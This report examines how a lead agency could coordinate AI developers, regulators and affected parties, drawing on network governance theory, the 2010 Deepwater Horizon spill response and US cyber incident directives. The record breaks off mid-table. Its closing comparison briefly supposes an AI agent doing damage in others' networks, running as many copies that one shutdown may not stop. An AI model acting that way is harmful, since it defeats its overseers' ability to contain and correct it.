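# How a lead agency coordinates AI developers, regulators and affected parties

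## What a lead agency is and when theory expects one to work

A lead agency is a body that coordinates several organisations in a shared task, whether or not it can give them orders. Governments name one when a problem cuts across the responsibilities of many bodies and none of them commands the rest, such as an oil spill, an attack on computer networks or a motorway through a wetland. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses the same problem. A small number of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models. Different regulators are responsible for different parts of the law that applies to those companies, and a person or firm harmed when a system goes wrong may never have dealt with its developer. United States agencies have used the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the full text of which appears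 in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The new term has the same legal definition for now, and it also appears in the name of the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

A lead agency deals with four kinds of party. A supporting agency is a public body that contributes its own powers or expertise under the lead's coordination. An invited participant is a company, expert or group that the lead asks to take part, with a defined role but usually no power to make decisions. The responsible party is the company whose operation or system caused the incident. Affected parties are those who bear the harm or the consequences, whether or not the lead has invited them to take part. One organisation can hold several of these positions; for example, a developer that advises the lead may later be the responsible party in an incident.

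A lead agency may hold any combination of four powers. It may convene the parties and ask for their cooperation. It may receive information that others volunteer or are legally required to report. It may direct a party to act or to hand over records. And it may punish a refusal, for example with a fine or the loss of a licence. In this report, directive power means only orders and demands for information that are backed by a penalty, because an order that nobody can enforce is close to a request. A lead that cannot fine a company can ask a supporting agency with that power to do so, but it then depends on that agency's judgement and timetable.

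### Roles in American environmental review

United States environmental-review law has a detailed model of such roles. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of certain actions, such as approving a highway, before they take them. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4336e. Definitions*, the lead agency is the one that proposed the action or, where two or more are involved, the one they designate. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lists the factors for them to consider: the size of each agency's involvement, its power to approve or reject the project, its knowledge of the environmental effects, and the duration and sequence of its involvement. Anyone substantially affected by the lack of a lead agency may ask the agencies to choose one. If they cannot agree within 45 days, that person may turn to the Council on Environmental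 Quality, a White House body, which has 40 days to choose for them, so a dispute can last 85 days within the rules.

Once in place, the lead supervises the environmental document, draws up a schedule, brings in the other agencies as early as practicable and considers their analyses. It has little power over them. If another agency is going to miss the schedule, the lead notifies that agency and asks it to take whatever measures it considers appropriate. The lead cannot compel the agency to act, but a project sponsor can go to court over a missed statutory deadline, and the judge can then set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away.

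Highway, transit and rail projects follow a more detailed procedure. The U.S. Code's *Efficient environmental reviews for project decisionmaking* names the Department of Transportation as lead agency in advance, and the department's guidance, *Section 139 Environmental Review Process* (2024), describes the other agencies' duties. A cooperating agency has legal jurisdiction over part of the project or special expertise in its effects. Under the Council's regulations as they stood in December 2024, it could write portions of the environmental analysis at the lead's request. A participating agency is any unit of federal, state, tribal or local government that may have an interest in the project and has joined the review; every cooperating agency is also a participating one. Participating agencies must notify the lead of problems early, comment within their own field by the scheduled date, and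 carry out their other legal reviews at the same time as the lead's. The lead must respond to their comments and obtain their agreement to the timetable. Taking part does not signal support for the project or expand an agency's legal authority.

The lead agency must write to every public body that may have an interest in the project, inviting it to participate and setting a deadline for the reply, normally 30 days at most. A federal agency that does not reply becomes a participating agency. To decline, it must state in writing that it has no jurisdiction, no relevant expertise or information and no intention of commenting. A state, tribal or local agency participates only if it accepts the invitation. The U.S. Department of Transportation notes that private companies and non-governmental organisations cannot be participating agencies, even when the project is their own.

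That last rule limits how far the model carries over to AI. In environmental law, a participating agency is a supporting agency, a public body with its own statute and budget. A lead agency for AI depends on companies for most of the information it needs. Companies in environmental review are mainly permit applicants, which gives them a strong reason to hand over information on time, but a developer whose model is already on the market may have no such reason.

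### Twelve parties and one hub

Suppose an incident involves twelve parties: three developers, five regulators, two infrastructure operators, an outside evaluator and a group of victims. If every party talks directly to every other, each maintains 11 channels, and since two parties share each channel, the total is 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66. If one party becomes the hub and the rest talk only to it, 11 channels are enough. In general, *n* parties need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels without a hub and *n* − 1 with one, so the difference grows quickly as parties are added. With six parties it is 15 channels versus 5, and with twenty it is 190 versus 19.

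The hub is also a single point of failure. If it drops out, the other eleven parties have no channels among them, whereas the full web would still have 55 after losing any one party. Even a hub that is still operating may have nobody on duty at the weekend, or may withhold a report that embarrasses it, and the other eleven do not learn whatever it fails to pass on. Adding a deputy hub with its own line to everyone raises the count to 21 channels, still less than a third of the full web's 66, and allows either hub to fail without cutting off the rest. These counts do not show whether the other eleven will tell the hub the truth.

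### Provan and Kenis on three forms of governance

The usual starting point for that question is the theory that Provan and Kenis, two scholars of organisations, set out in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008). They study networks of three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal as well as their own goals. They define such a network as effective when it achieves something its members could not normally achieve separately. They don't specify who should judge the result, which matters a good deal where developers, regulators and victims want different things.

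They distinguish three forms. Under shared governance, the members run the network themselves, through regular meetings or informally. They have no separate office and hold roughly equal power over joint decisions, even where they differ in size. In the lead-organisation form, one member coordinates the network, and all major decisions pass through it. This member also does the network's ordinary work, as a hospital does in a community health network or a police department in community policing. The members may choose it, or a funder may impose it. A network administrative organisation exists only to govern the network and provides none of its services. It can be a single facilitator, or an office with a director, staff and a board on which members sit.

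A government's lead agency can take either of the two centralised forms. A regulator that coordinates other regulators and also inspects companies itself is a lead organisation. An office that only coordinates is an administrative organisation. In the example above, it would be a thirteenth party with a channel to each of the other twelve.

In this theory, which form works depends on four conditions. The first is trust, and how it is distributed among members matters more than how deep it is. Shared governance needs many members to trust many others. A lead organisation needs much less trust, because each member only has to trust the lead. An administrative organisation falls in between, because the members must work together to monitor it.

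Drawing on research on small groups, Provan and Kenis write that shared governance seems most likely to work with fewer than six to eight organisations. In larger networks, members either neglect common problems or spend their time coordinating across ten, twenty or more partners. Provan and Kenis write that the number of potential relationships grows exponentially, but it grows with the square of the membership, which is still steep enough for their argument. Administrative organisations cope with the largest networks.

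The effect of agreement on goals is less simple. When agreement is high, members can govern themselves, and when it is moderately high, an administrative organisation can govern them. A lead organisation works best when agreement is moderately low, because it makes most decisions itself without waiting for consensus. Provan and Kenis expect this arrangement to work in the short run but doubt that it lasts. If members agree on almost nothing, there may be little point in having a network.

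The remaining condition is the need for joint competence, meaning skills that the network requires as a whole but its members may lack, such as monitoring quality, settling conflicts or dealing with outside funders. This need grows as the members' tasks depend more on one another. An administrative organisation can hire people with these skills, but a lead organisation's own skills may not match what the other members need, and it may not want to pay for more.

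| Form | Trust among members | Number of participants | Agreement on goals | Need for joint competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Dense, widely spread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Administrative organisation | Moderate, members monitor the body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

The central prediction is that the more of the four conditions a network's form fails to fit, and the worse the mismatch, the more likely the network is to achieve little, dissolve or change its form.

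AI developers and their regulators do not fit neatly into any one row. The developers compete, and Provan and Kenis observe that competition makes organisations reluctant to share information even when their purposes are similar. Low trust and modest agreement favour a lead organisation. But few regulators have the skills to judge whether a model is dangerous or to reconstruct what an AI agent did in somebody else's network, and a high need for joint competence favours a separate body. Whichever form a government picks will fit some of the four conditions poorly, and the theory does not rank them by importance.

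Even a form that fits leaves three tensions to manage. The first is between efficiency and inclusion. Wide participation builds trust but takes time, and initially enthusiastic members burn out until a few do most of the work. A lead organisation is quicker, but the other members may lose commitment and the network may come to serve the lead's own needs. An administrative organisation balances the two better, though it also favours efficiency.

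A network also needs legitimacy with both its members and outsiders, and these needs are in tension. Members have to believe that working with rivals benefits them, and outsiders have to see the network as a real entity with someone to speak for it. Shared governance is better at building legitimacy with members, while a lead organisation is better at building it with outsiders. An administrative organisation tends to attend to one group and then the other, often only after a crisis with the one it neglected.

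Networks also need flexibility, to respond to new demands, and stability, so that partners learn one another's strengths. Shared governance leans towards flexibility, while the two centralised forms, a lead organisation and an administrative organisation, lean towards stability. Provan and Kenis therefore expect networks to change mostly by moving from shared governance to either centralised form, or from a lead organisation to an administrative one. They think a return to shared governance is unlikely, and they expect administrative organisations to change least of all. If they are right, a government that sets up the wrong kind of coordinating office will find it hard to replace.

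The table rests on limited evidence. Provan and Kenis built the scheme from a literature review and their own observation of networks, and they offer it as eight propositions for others to test. They say that empirical research on how the three tensions occur was missing. The findings they rely on come from small samples. Provan had earlier compared four community mental health systems and identified stability as a major factor in how well a network served its clients, even where money was short. The account of legitimacy draws on research into networks of small firms.

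A later systematic review, *Modes of Network Governance Revisited*, covered empirical papers that cite the original article. It found that the theory had grown into an established research agenda over some fifteen years but still needs further development and testing, particularly on when and why to use formal structures of authority. Because the sample consists of papers that cite the scheme, it is good evidence that researchers find the scheme's vocabulary useful, but weaker evidence that the scheme can predict which networks will succeed.

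The theory is also limited when applied to governments, because Provan and Kenis treat conformity to a network's rules as purely voluntary. A lead agency with directive power can make a distrustful company report, but the table has no column for such power. The predictions should therefore hold best for lead agencies that have only convening power.

### Forums and overlapping agencies

In *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), Ansell and Gash reviewed 137 cases from a range of policy sectors in which public agencies brought public and private parties into a common forum to seek decisions by consensus. Within the collaborative process, they found that face-to-face dialogue, trust building, commitment and a shared understanding of the problem were crucial. They also describe a virtuous cycle in which forums that focus on "small wins", or modest early results, deepen the trust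 and commitment needed for larger ones.

This partly answers a question that Provan and Kenis leave open. In the table, trust is a condition that a network has or lacks when somebody chooses its form, but in the 137 cases a well-run process could produce more of it. A lead agency without directive power might then start with something small, such as a common template for incident reports, before asking for anything more demanding. However, scholars chose which cases to write up, so the cases may not be typical. Trust that grows in stages also takes time, so it helps in an emergency only if the forum was already meeting.

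The choice of participants also matters. According to the Collaborative Governance Case Database, a public collection of cases, a later article by Ansell and four colleagues drew on its cases to study which partners a collaboration should include, and found that conditions in place before the collaboration began made a difference.

Public agencies have a further problem, which is that legislators often give several of them overlapping or fragmented authority over the same field. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) focuses on this problem. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety and twelve deal with exports, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. If twelve agencies all consulted one another, they would need 66 channels, as in the earlier example. Shared authority is common. According to *When we walk in the White House,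 we’re joined at the hip*, the average American law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, and most joint policymaking among agencies is voluntary, with no formal requirement from Congress or the president.

Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies will not solve the problems that overlap creates. In *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities* (2012), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), they turn to tools that keep the agencies separate. A statute can require one agency to consult another, and agencies can sign formal agreements about who does what or make policy jointly. ACUS, an official advisory body on administrative procedure, based a recommendation on the report.

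In reply, Biber (2012) welcomed the attention to multiple agencies but thought lawmakers would always have to decide how far to lump decisions on different issues together and how far to split them. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, worries that when Congress writes coordination into statute, it may blur the lines of accountability within the executive and insulate agencies from the president. Shared decisions can also weaken accountability to the public, because if five agencies make a decision together and it turns out badly, each can blame the other four. Naming a lead agency gives the public someone to hold responsible, which is fair only if the lead had the power to affect the result.

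### Staged plans and five questions

A coordinator's work changes over time, so a staged plan divides it into three stages. In the first hours and days, the lead and the responsible party try to stop the harm, find out who is exposed and warn them. They have incomplete facts, and the people involved have often never met. Over the following months, they look for the cause, check that temporary fixes hold and work out who owes what to whom. Long-term measures change the standing arrangements through new law, technical standards or a permanent office with its own budget.

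The theories give some reason to plan these stages separately. In the first days, a lead organisation can act without waiting for agreement, and this is the only setting in which Provan and Kenis expect it to manage a divided network. The small wins that Ansell and Gash describe take months. A permanent office resembles an administrative organisation, the form towards which networks are expected to drift. Different bodies may therefore lead at different stages, provided that the plan sets when each hands over to the next. One risk of staging is that a long-term measure with no date or owner is easy to put off.

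Five questions make it possible to compare one lead agency with another, whether the trouble is oil, malicious software or an AI agent.

1. *Who named the lead, and what can it compel?* A lead that takes office by statute, by presidential order or by agreement among its peers starts with different powers. It also matters whether anyone named it before the trouble began. Environmental review can afford 85 days to settle the point, and an emergency cannot.

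2. *Whom does the lead invite, and in what role?* An adviser, a supplier of information and a party with a vote have different reasons to cooperate. Affected parties are the easiest to leave out, because the lead may not yet know who they are.

3. *What information reaches the lead, and how fast?* A hub can pass on only what it receives. The responsible party usually knows most and has most to lose by telling, so a legal duty to report within a fixed number of hours differs greatly from a promise to share.

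4. *What does the plan provide for the first days, the next months and the long term?* Some arrangements cover only one of the three, such as an emergency procedure with no provision for later reform, or a programme of reform with no telephone number for tonight.

5. *What happened?* Meetings and signed agreements show that the lead was active. Whether the harm stopped sooner, or the people at risk heard in time to protect themselves, is a separate matter, and for arrangements that no serious incident has yet tried, the answer is still unknown.

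## The Coast Guard and BP in the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The rig had been drilling the Macondo well for the oil company BP, 45 miles offshore in water 5,000 feet deep. It sank two days later, and oil flowed from the broken pipe on the seabed until 15 July. By October the government estimated that 4.9 million barrels had leaked. The United States Coast Guard led the response and had wide legal powers over BP, the responsible party. But BP controlled the machines working at the well, and the Coast Guard knew little about how to close a well.

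### What the Coast Guard could order

When the spill began in April 2010, the National Contingency Plan already put the Coast Guard in charge of responding to spills in coastal waters. The plan is a set of federal regulations that dates from 1968, and Congress had it expanded through the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska. Under the act, the responsible party must take part in the clean-up and pay for removing the oil and for specified damages. For an offshore rig, that party is the company holding the lease or permit for the area, so BP's duties did not depend on an inquiry into the cause.

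The officer in charge is the federal on-scene coordinator, whom the Coast Guard designates before any spill occurs. *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a staff draft paper from the National Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama set up to investigate the disaster, describes the coordinator's powers and duties. In an ordinary spill, the coordinator may let the responsible party clean up under supervision. If the spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct all of the work. The coordinator works with a state representative and the responsible party in a unified command, and makes the final decision when they disagree.

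For a "spill of national significance", a category first used in 2010, the plan adds a National Incident Commander, who speaks to the public and affected parties and coordinates resources nationally. The regulation leaves the rest of the job undefined. Admiral Thad Allen, the first to hold the post, explained his legal position in the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010). He lost his powers as head of the Coast Guard when he left that post on 25 May, so the Secretary of Homeland Security, Janet Napolitano, had to delegate to him the power to direct removal work. He never received the power to issue administrative orders and would have had to ask the on-scene coordinator, nominally his junior, to issue one. Allen still issued 17 directives to BP about stopping the flow.

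If BP had refused to pay, the government could have drawn on the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund and tried to recover the costs from the company. However, it could spend only $1 billion from the fund on any one incident, and by 19 September BP had reportedly spent over $9.5 billion on the response. The Coast Guard had the authority to give BP orders, but it could not have paid for the same work from the fund.

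### From the explosion to the sealed well

The first on-scene coordinator was Captain Joseph Paradis, whose unit was already handling the fire and the rescue. Rear Admiral Mary Landry soon replaced him. The unified command set up in a BP training centre in Louisiana, with another post inside BP's Houston headquarters. Responders expected BP to control the well quickly, and at least one senior Coast Guard official hesitated to open more command posts, thinking the oil would stay at sea. The declaration of national significance came on 29 April. Allen was appointed the next day, ten days after the explosion.

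BP first tried to use remotely operated vehicles to close the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on the wellhead that should have sealed the well. According to one Coast Guard official, it spent five days on this before serious work began on a containment dome. The dome failed because gas and cold water formed solid hydrates inside it. In late May BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the well and debris into the blowout preventer, but this also failed. It then collected some of the oil through a loose cap while it prepared a tight one. BP fitted the tight cap on 12 July and closed its valves on 15 July, stopping the flow. On 4 August it announced that heavy mud had forced the oil back down into the reservoir, and on 5 August it sealed the well with cement. A relief well that BP had been drilling since May later reached the bottom of Macondo, and the crew filled Macondo with cement. Allen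 declared it dead on 19 September.

In theory, the Coast Guard approved each of these steps, but some of its officers told the staff of the National Oil Spill Commission that in the early weeks they had been more like observers. Daily briefings lacked detail. The Coast Guard trains its people to deal with oil on the surface, and when the government searched its other agencies, including the military, for knowledge of blowouts, it found almost none. BP also controlled all vessel traffic above the well. It had a valid safety reason, since a movement of a few feet could wreck an operation, but this control let BP decide who could get close enough to take measurements.

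The balance between the government and BP changed when the government brought in its own experts. Steven Chu, the Energy Secretary and a Nobel laureate in physics, met BP in Houston on 12 May with a group of scientists. They had no formal place in the unified command, and the Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill* reports that they worked in the same building as the other federal officials but 15 floors away. One employee of the offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, spent over two months in Houston without dealing with the national laboratory scientists.

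Around the end of May, the White House asked Chu's team to take a larger role. BP then began seeking the team's approval before sending its plans to Allen, and the team eventually held a veto. The government also consulted experts from other oil companies. On 8 June Rear Admiral James Watson, who had succeeded Landry, gave BP 72 hours to produce a plan for collecting the oil. Scientists new to deep-sea drilling took about six weeks from the explosion to build real oversight, but *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), the law blog Legal Planet's account of the Commission's staff papers, calls their speed "truly impressive".

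Supporting agencies also did not work together as the plan intended. The National Response Team, a standing group of federal agencies, was supposed to settle policy questions between them. Once Cabinet members joined its calls, the team mostly prepared briefings for those members, and Allen's staff had to create a substitute with members from more than 20 agencies. Decisions on dispersants, the chemicals that break up oil slicks, moved from regional officials to the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Responders who had spent years agreeing on rules for using dispersants could not see why political appointees were starting again.

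More than 47,000 people took part in the clean-up. They burned off over 11 million gallons of oil (roughly 260,000 barrels) in 411 controlled burns and skimmed 34.7 million gallons of oily water. BP put $20 billion into a trust fund for claims and damage to natural resources. By the time of Allen's report, a federal team had overseen more than $875 million in claim payments involving over 200,000 individuals, businesses and public bodies.

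The offshore regulator changed more slowly. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement replaced the Minerals Management Service. By November 2013, a separate Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement existed, and the National Academies (2013) wrote to the chief of its Oil Spill Response Division that month. The division gave the regulator a named office for spill response, though its existence alone does not show that the next response would go better.

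### How much oil was flowing

BP and the public both wanted the well closed, but their interests in measuring the flow differed because the Clean Water Act allowed a civil penalty of $1,000 for each barrel spilled, rising to $3,000 for gross negligence. A flow of 5,000 barrels a day for 87 days would total 435,000 barrels, for a penalty of $435 million at the lower rate. For 4.9 million barrels, the penalty would be $4.9 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher rate.

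The National Oil Spill Commission's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, another draft staff paper, traces the early estimates. On 22 April the Coast Guard told reporters that the rig was leaking 8,000 barrels a day. The next day Landry said that no oil was leaking from the wellhead or the riser, the pipe that had connected the wellhead to the rig, although nobody had inspected the riser. BP's vehicles found two leaks in it within 24 hours. The new official figure, up to 1,000 barrels a day, appears to have come from BP with no supporting documents.

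A scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) thought this was far too low, and on 26 April he emailed Landry's scientific adviser an unsolicited one-page estimate. He assumed a round opening 40 centimetres wide, a flow of 15 centimetres a second and a mixture that was half oil and half gas and other material. That comes to about 10,200 barrels a day, including 5,100 of oil. He noted that the speed could be from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which gives 2,400 to 10,200 barrels of oil a day. He also left out the second leak. The scientist called the result very rough and meant it as a warning, but on 28 April Landry announced that the output could be as much as 5,000 barrels a day, and this remained the official figure for a month.

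Outsiders had less information than BP and the Coast Guard, but most of their estimates of the flow rate were more accurate. John Amos, founder of the website SkyTruth, used satellite images, and Ian MacDonald, an oceanographer, used a Coast Guard map and an established scale relating a slick's colour to its thickness. Experts regard such methods as unreliable for large spills. The outsiders' estimates improved after 12 May, when BP released thirty seconds of video from the end of the riser. Within a day, three scientists had used the video to estimate the flow. Timothy Crone compared the brightness of points along the plume to find its speed, Steven Wereley used a computer to track the plume's billows from frame to frame, and Eugene Chiang used the angle at which the oil rose.

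| Date in 2010 | Source of the estimate | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Official, apparently from BP | Up to 1,000 |
| 27 April | Amos | 5,000–20,000 |
| 28 April | Official, from NOAA | 5,000 |
| 1 May | MacDonald | 26,500 |
| 13 May | Crone | 25,000–50,000 |
| 13 May | Chiang | 10,000–50,000 |
| 13 May | Wereley | About 36,000 |
| 19 May | Wereley, with the second leak | About 50,000 |
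| October | Average implied by the official total | About 56,000 |

The three figures for 13 May assume that half the flow was oil, as people then believed, and exclude the second leak. BP responded that nobody could estimate the flow accurately. Five days later it released video of the second leak, which let Wereley raise his figure to within about a tenth of the average implied by the later official total. The government set up a Flow Rate Technical Group of federal and university scientists to address the gap between its figures and the outsiders', and on 27 May the group replaced the official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day with a new one.

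Staff of the National Oil Spill Commission thought the government might have done better from the start if it had used more of its own specialists or shared its data with outside ones. Sharing the data would have cost almost nothing. Responders told the staff that the low estimates had made no difference, because the Coast Guard always prepares for the worst case. That may be true of boats and skimmers, but the declaration of national significance came only after the official estimate had risen fivefold, and a higher figure in the first week might have led to an earlier declaration. The low estimates also damaged public trust, which the government needed when it told people that beaches and seafood were safe.

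### Governors, parishes and fishing communities

Gulf state officials knew much more about hurricanes than oil spills. After a hurricane, the states direct the response and the federal government supports them with money and supplies. In an oil spill, the National Contingency Plan has a federal officer direct the response, and the states take part. State officials had signed the area plans for oil spills, but some apparently had little idea what was in them. A state official reportedly told a Coast Guard responder "I didn't sign that" when shown one of the plans.

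All five Gulf governors at some point made themselves their state's on-scene coordinator. Louisiana caused the most difficulty. Its representative at the unified command could not even approve the daily agenda, according to *State and Local Roles*, part of a web version of the Commission's report posted by IADC, a drilling contractors' association. Most decisions had to go through Governor Bobby Jindal's office. The regional plan did not mention local communities. Coast Guard planners said they had invited Louisiana's parishes, the local equivalent of counties, to meetings but few came, while parish representatives said nobody had invited them to exercises.

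BP's direct payments to states and parishes made coordination harder. States and parishes needed the federal coordinator's agreement to spend from the trust fund, which gave the Coast Guard some control over what they did. They could spend BP's money without following the federal plan. On 5 May BP gave Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida $25 million each, and it later paid individual parishes around $500,000 to $1 million. Some recipients bought boom, the floating barrier that holds back oil, which left less for the unified command. Others set up their own operating centres.

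Floating boom was popular because people on shore could see it. Louisiana Governor Bobby Jindal complained that he had asked for 5 million feet and received 786,185. Responders put boom in tidal channels where it did not work and on shores where they expected no oil, and parish presidents later tried to stop responders from removing it. From late May, the Coast Guard posted senior liaison officers to parishes and coastal counties, and the White House held a daily call with the governors. Relations improved, and the Commission's staff thought early relations might have been better if the liaison officers had been there from the start.

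Fishing communities had even less of a formal role. Federal bodies decided where fishing could continue, and the fishermen's interests reached the command mainly through politicians. From the early days of the spill, Billy Nungesser, president of Plaquemines Parish in Louisiana, sought funds to pay local fishermen to lay boom. Governors used the daily call to raise seafood testing and mental health. The Oil Pollution Act gave Allen little help with either, since it dealt mainly with removing oil and compensating for environmental damage. The claims process could pay fishermen for lost income, but it gave them no say in the response.

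The dispute over sand berms combined these problems. On 8 May Nungesser and Jindal proposed building walls of dredged sand along Louisiana's barrier islands to stop the oil before it reached the marshes. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to issue the permit, feared the berms would disrupt tidal flows, and government scientists doubted they would work. After Nungesser's complaints made national news, the Corps approved part of the plan on 27 May. BP provided $360 million for the work. Federal officials stopped the dredging on 22 June and let it resume a week later at a more distant site.

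Building 10 miles of berm took five months and cost about $220 million, according to IADC's *Sand Berms*, which cites the Commission's report. Louisiana's leaders had said in May that they could already have built that much if the Corps had approved their request at once. JLC's *Louisiana Oil-Spill Berms Under Study* reports that the contractor had finished 6 percent of the project when BP closed the well. No estimate of the oil the berms caught is much above 1,000 barrels, which puts the cost at around $220,000 a barrel. Burning, skimming and dispersants removed or dispersed between 890,000 and 1.85 million barrels, according to a summary by the environmental journalists' society SEJ.

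The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Berms cost BP 200M* (2010) reported that the Commission called the berms "underwhelmingly effective, overwhelmingly expensive" and that Jindal dismissed its report as "partisan revisionist history at taxpayer expense". Jindal had a point about the long term, since the Commission accepted that the sand might help restore Louisiana's eroding coast. About $140 million of BP's money remained that autumn, and SEJ's *Louisiana Rethinks Its Sand Berms* describes federal officials and scientists urging the state to spend it directly on restoration, which BP said it would support. But the berms failed as a way to stop oil, and the lead agency had allowed them largely because of political pressure.

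### What the reviews found

According to IADC's *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, the main finding on containment in the National Oil Spill Commission's *Final Report* (11 January 2011) was that the government had been unprepared to oversee the closing of a deep-water well, and that the industry had no proven way to close one quickly other than the blowout preventer. Both should have anticipated such a spill. The Coast Guard had rehearsed one in a 2002 New Orleans exercise that simulated a blowout about 80 miles from Macondo, but no mayors or parish presidents took part. Another large exercise took place in March 2010, a month before the explosion, without any Cabinet-level officials.

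The *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011), which the U.S. Coast Guard commissioned, was critical of the service. The Coast Guard's spill programme had declined over a decade in which homeland security took priority, and few officers had experience of a large spill because prevention had been successful. Area plans were inadequate. Some sections were still marked "To Be Developed", and the plans omitted the worst case from offshore wells. The reviewers thought that engaging local officials before the spill might have avoided much of the political pressure.

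The team also found that the command system could grow with the disaster, that responders improvised well, and that BP and Coast Guard staff worked effectively together. It found "absolutely no evidence" of collusion between BP and the Coast Guard. The team included members from other federal agencies and the states, but it was not looking for fault and did not try to decide which witnesses to believe, so this finding deserves less weight than one from a formal investigation.

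Allen defended the partnership with BP on principle. The law requires the polluter to pay and clean up, and the government deliberately keeps little clean-up equipment of its own. By his count, BP's spending and its trust fund had saved taxpayers nearly $30 billion. He blamed much of the trouble on the "political and social nullification" of the plan, meaning that the public and many officials refused to accept BP's legal role. Napolitano was one of those officials. At a press conference on 29 April, she immediately corrected a Coast Guard admiral who called BP "our partner".

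Allen had earlier suggested that an independent person with no duty to BP's shareholders approve spending on the company's behalf. He withdrew the idea in his report because he thought people had mistaken it for a call to change the plan. He was probably right that the government could not have done without BP. But his defence does not address the problem with the flow rate, where the Coast Guard relied on a company with a financial reason to prefer a low number. The Commission's staff suggested closer oversight specifically on issues where the company's interests and the public's diverge, which would have left BP free to keep working to close the well.

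Provan and Kenis's theory partly fits the case. A lead organisation suited parties that agreed on little, but the Coast Guard lacked the skills that the network needed most.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

A lead agency for AI would face the same dependence, with fewer ways to work around it. Oil floats, so Amos could use public satellite images to challenge the official figure within a week. The traces of an AI agent's actions are mostly in private computer logs, and an outsider may not know there is anything to look for. Macondo was also a single well at a known place, and closing it ended the flow, whereas an AI model can run in many places at once, so stopping one copy may not stop the others.

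The law also made BP responsible as leaseholder before anyone knew the cause, and it based the penalty on the amount of oil spilled, which scientists could eventually measure. When an AI agent does damage, one company may have trained the model, another may have deployed it and a third may own the computers it used. Unless a statute already specifies which of them pays, the lead agency has to start by asking all three for help while each has a reason to blame the others.

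## Divided leadership in United States cyber incidents

One Coast Guard officer has final authority over the response to an oil spill, but no official has that authority in a serious cyber attack on the United States. Under a directive that President Obama issued in July 2016, three federal agencies each lead one part of the response, and the organisation under attack runs its own recovery. MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response* quotes Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, who said the directive would help answer a question she heard too often after attacks: "who do I call for help?" Under the directive, whom to call depends on the kind of help needed.

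### Presidential Policy Directive 41

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41, applies to any cyber incident. A cyber incident is an event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks, the information on them or the equipment they control.

Under the directive, the Department of Justice, through the FBI, leads threat response, which includes investigating, collecting evidence at the victim's site, identifying the attacker and looking for ways to disrupt the attack. The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means giving the victim technical help and finding others with the same weakness. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads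 intelligence support, which includes analysing threats and identifying what the government does not yet know.

These jobs can conflict. An investigator may want to leave an intruder's traces untouched, while the owner of the affected computers wants to get them running again. Under PPD-41, responders have to balance these needs, but neither lead can overrule the other.

A federal agency hit by a cyberattack manages the effects on its own operations, customers and staff. Even if the attack affects several agencies, the owner of a system decides when to restart it. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the lead agencies can only send the owner a written recommendation. The government also normally stays out of a private victim's business decisions, and generally lets the victim decide about notifying the public and other affected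 companies. This lets a company call the FBI with less risk of publicity, but people at risk may have to wait for the victim to warn them.

For a significant incident, the agencies work through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Senior officials of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, can order a group to form. So can the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee that coordinates cyber policy. Two or more agencies that regularly sit on that committee can request a group. One must form if a significant incident affects infrastructure that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as critical enough that an attack could have catastrophic regional or national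 effects.

The usual members are the three lead agencies and the agency responsible for any affected industry, such as the Treasury for banking. State governments, foreign counterparts, non-governmental organisations and companies may join if the incident requires it. Each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment, and disputes go to the Cyber Response Group. PPD-41 gives none of the agencies new legal powers. It sets no deadline in hours for sharing information, but the first agency to learn of an incident must "rapidly" notify the others.

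Under the annex, a group dissolves when the incident no longer requires enhanced coordination, or when one agency can manage what remains. The chair of the Cyber Response Group must then order a review, with a report due within 30 days. Agencies must respond by changing their plans where necessary.

### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

Two coordination groups overlapped in early 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined both in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022).

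SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that many federal agencies used to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service breached the company as early as January 2019 and hid a back door in a genuine version of Orion. From early 2020, the service used the back door to enter the networks of agencies and companies. CISA first alerted federal agencies in December 2020, after the security company FireEye discovered the campaign while investigating a breach of its own systems.

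In March 2021 Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, its email software for organisations that run their own servers. Microsoft estimated that about 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk.

| | SolarWinds | Microsoft Exchange |
|---|---|---|
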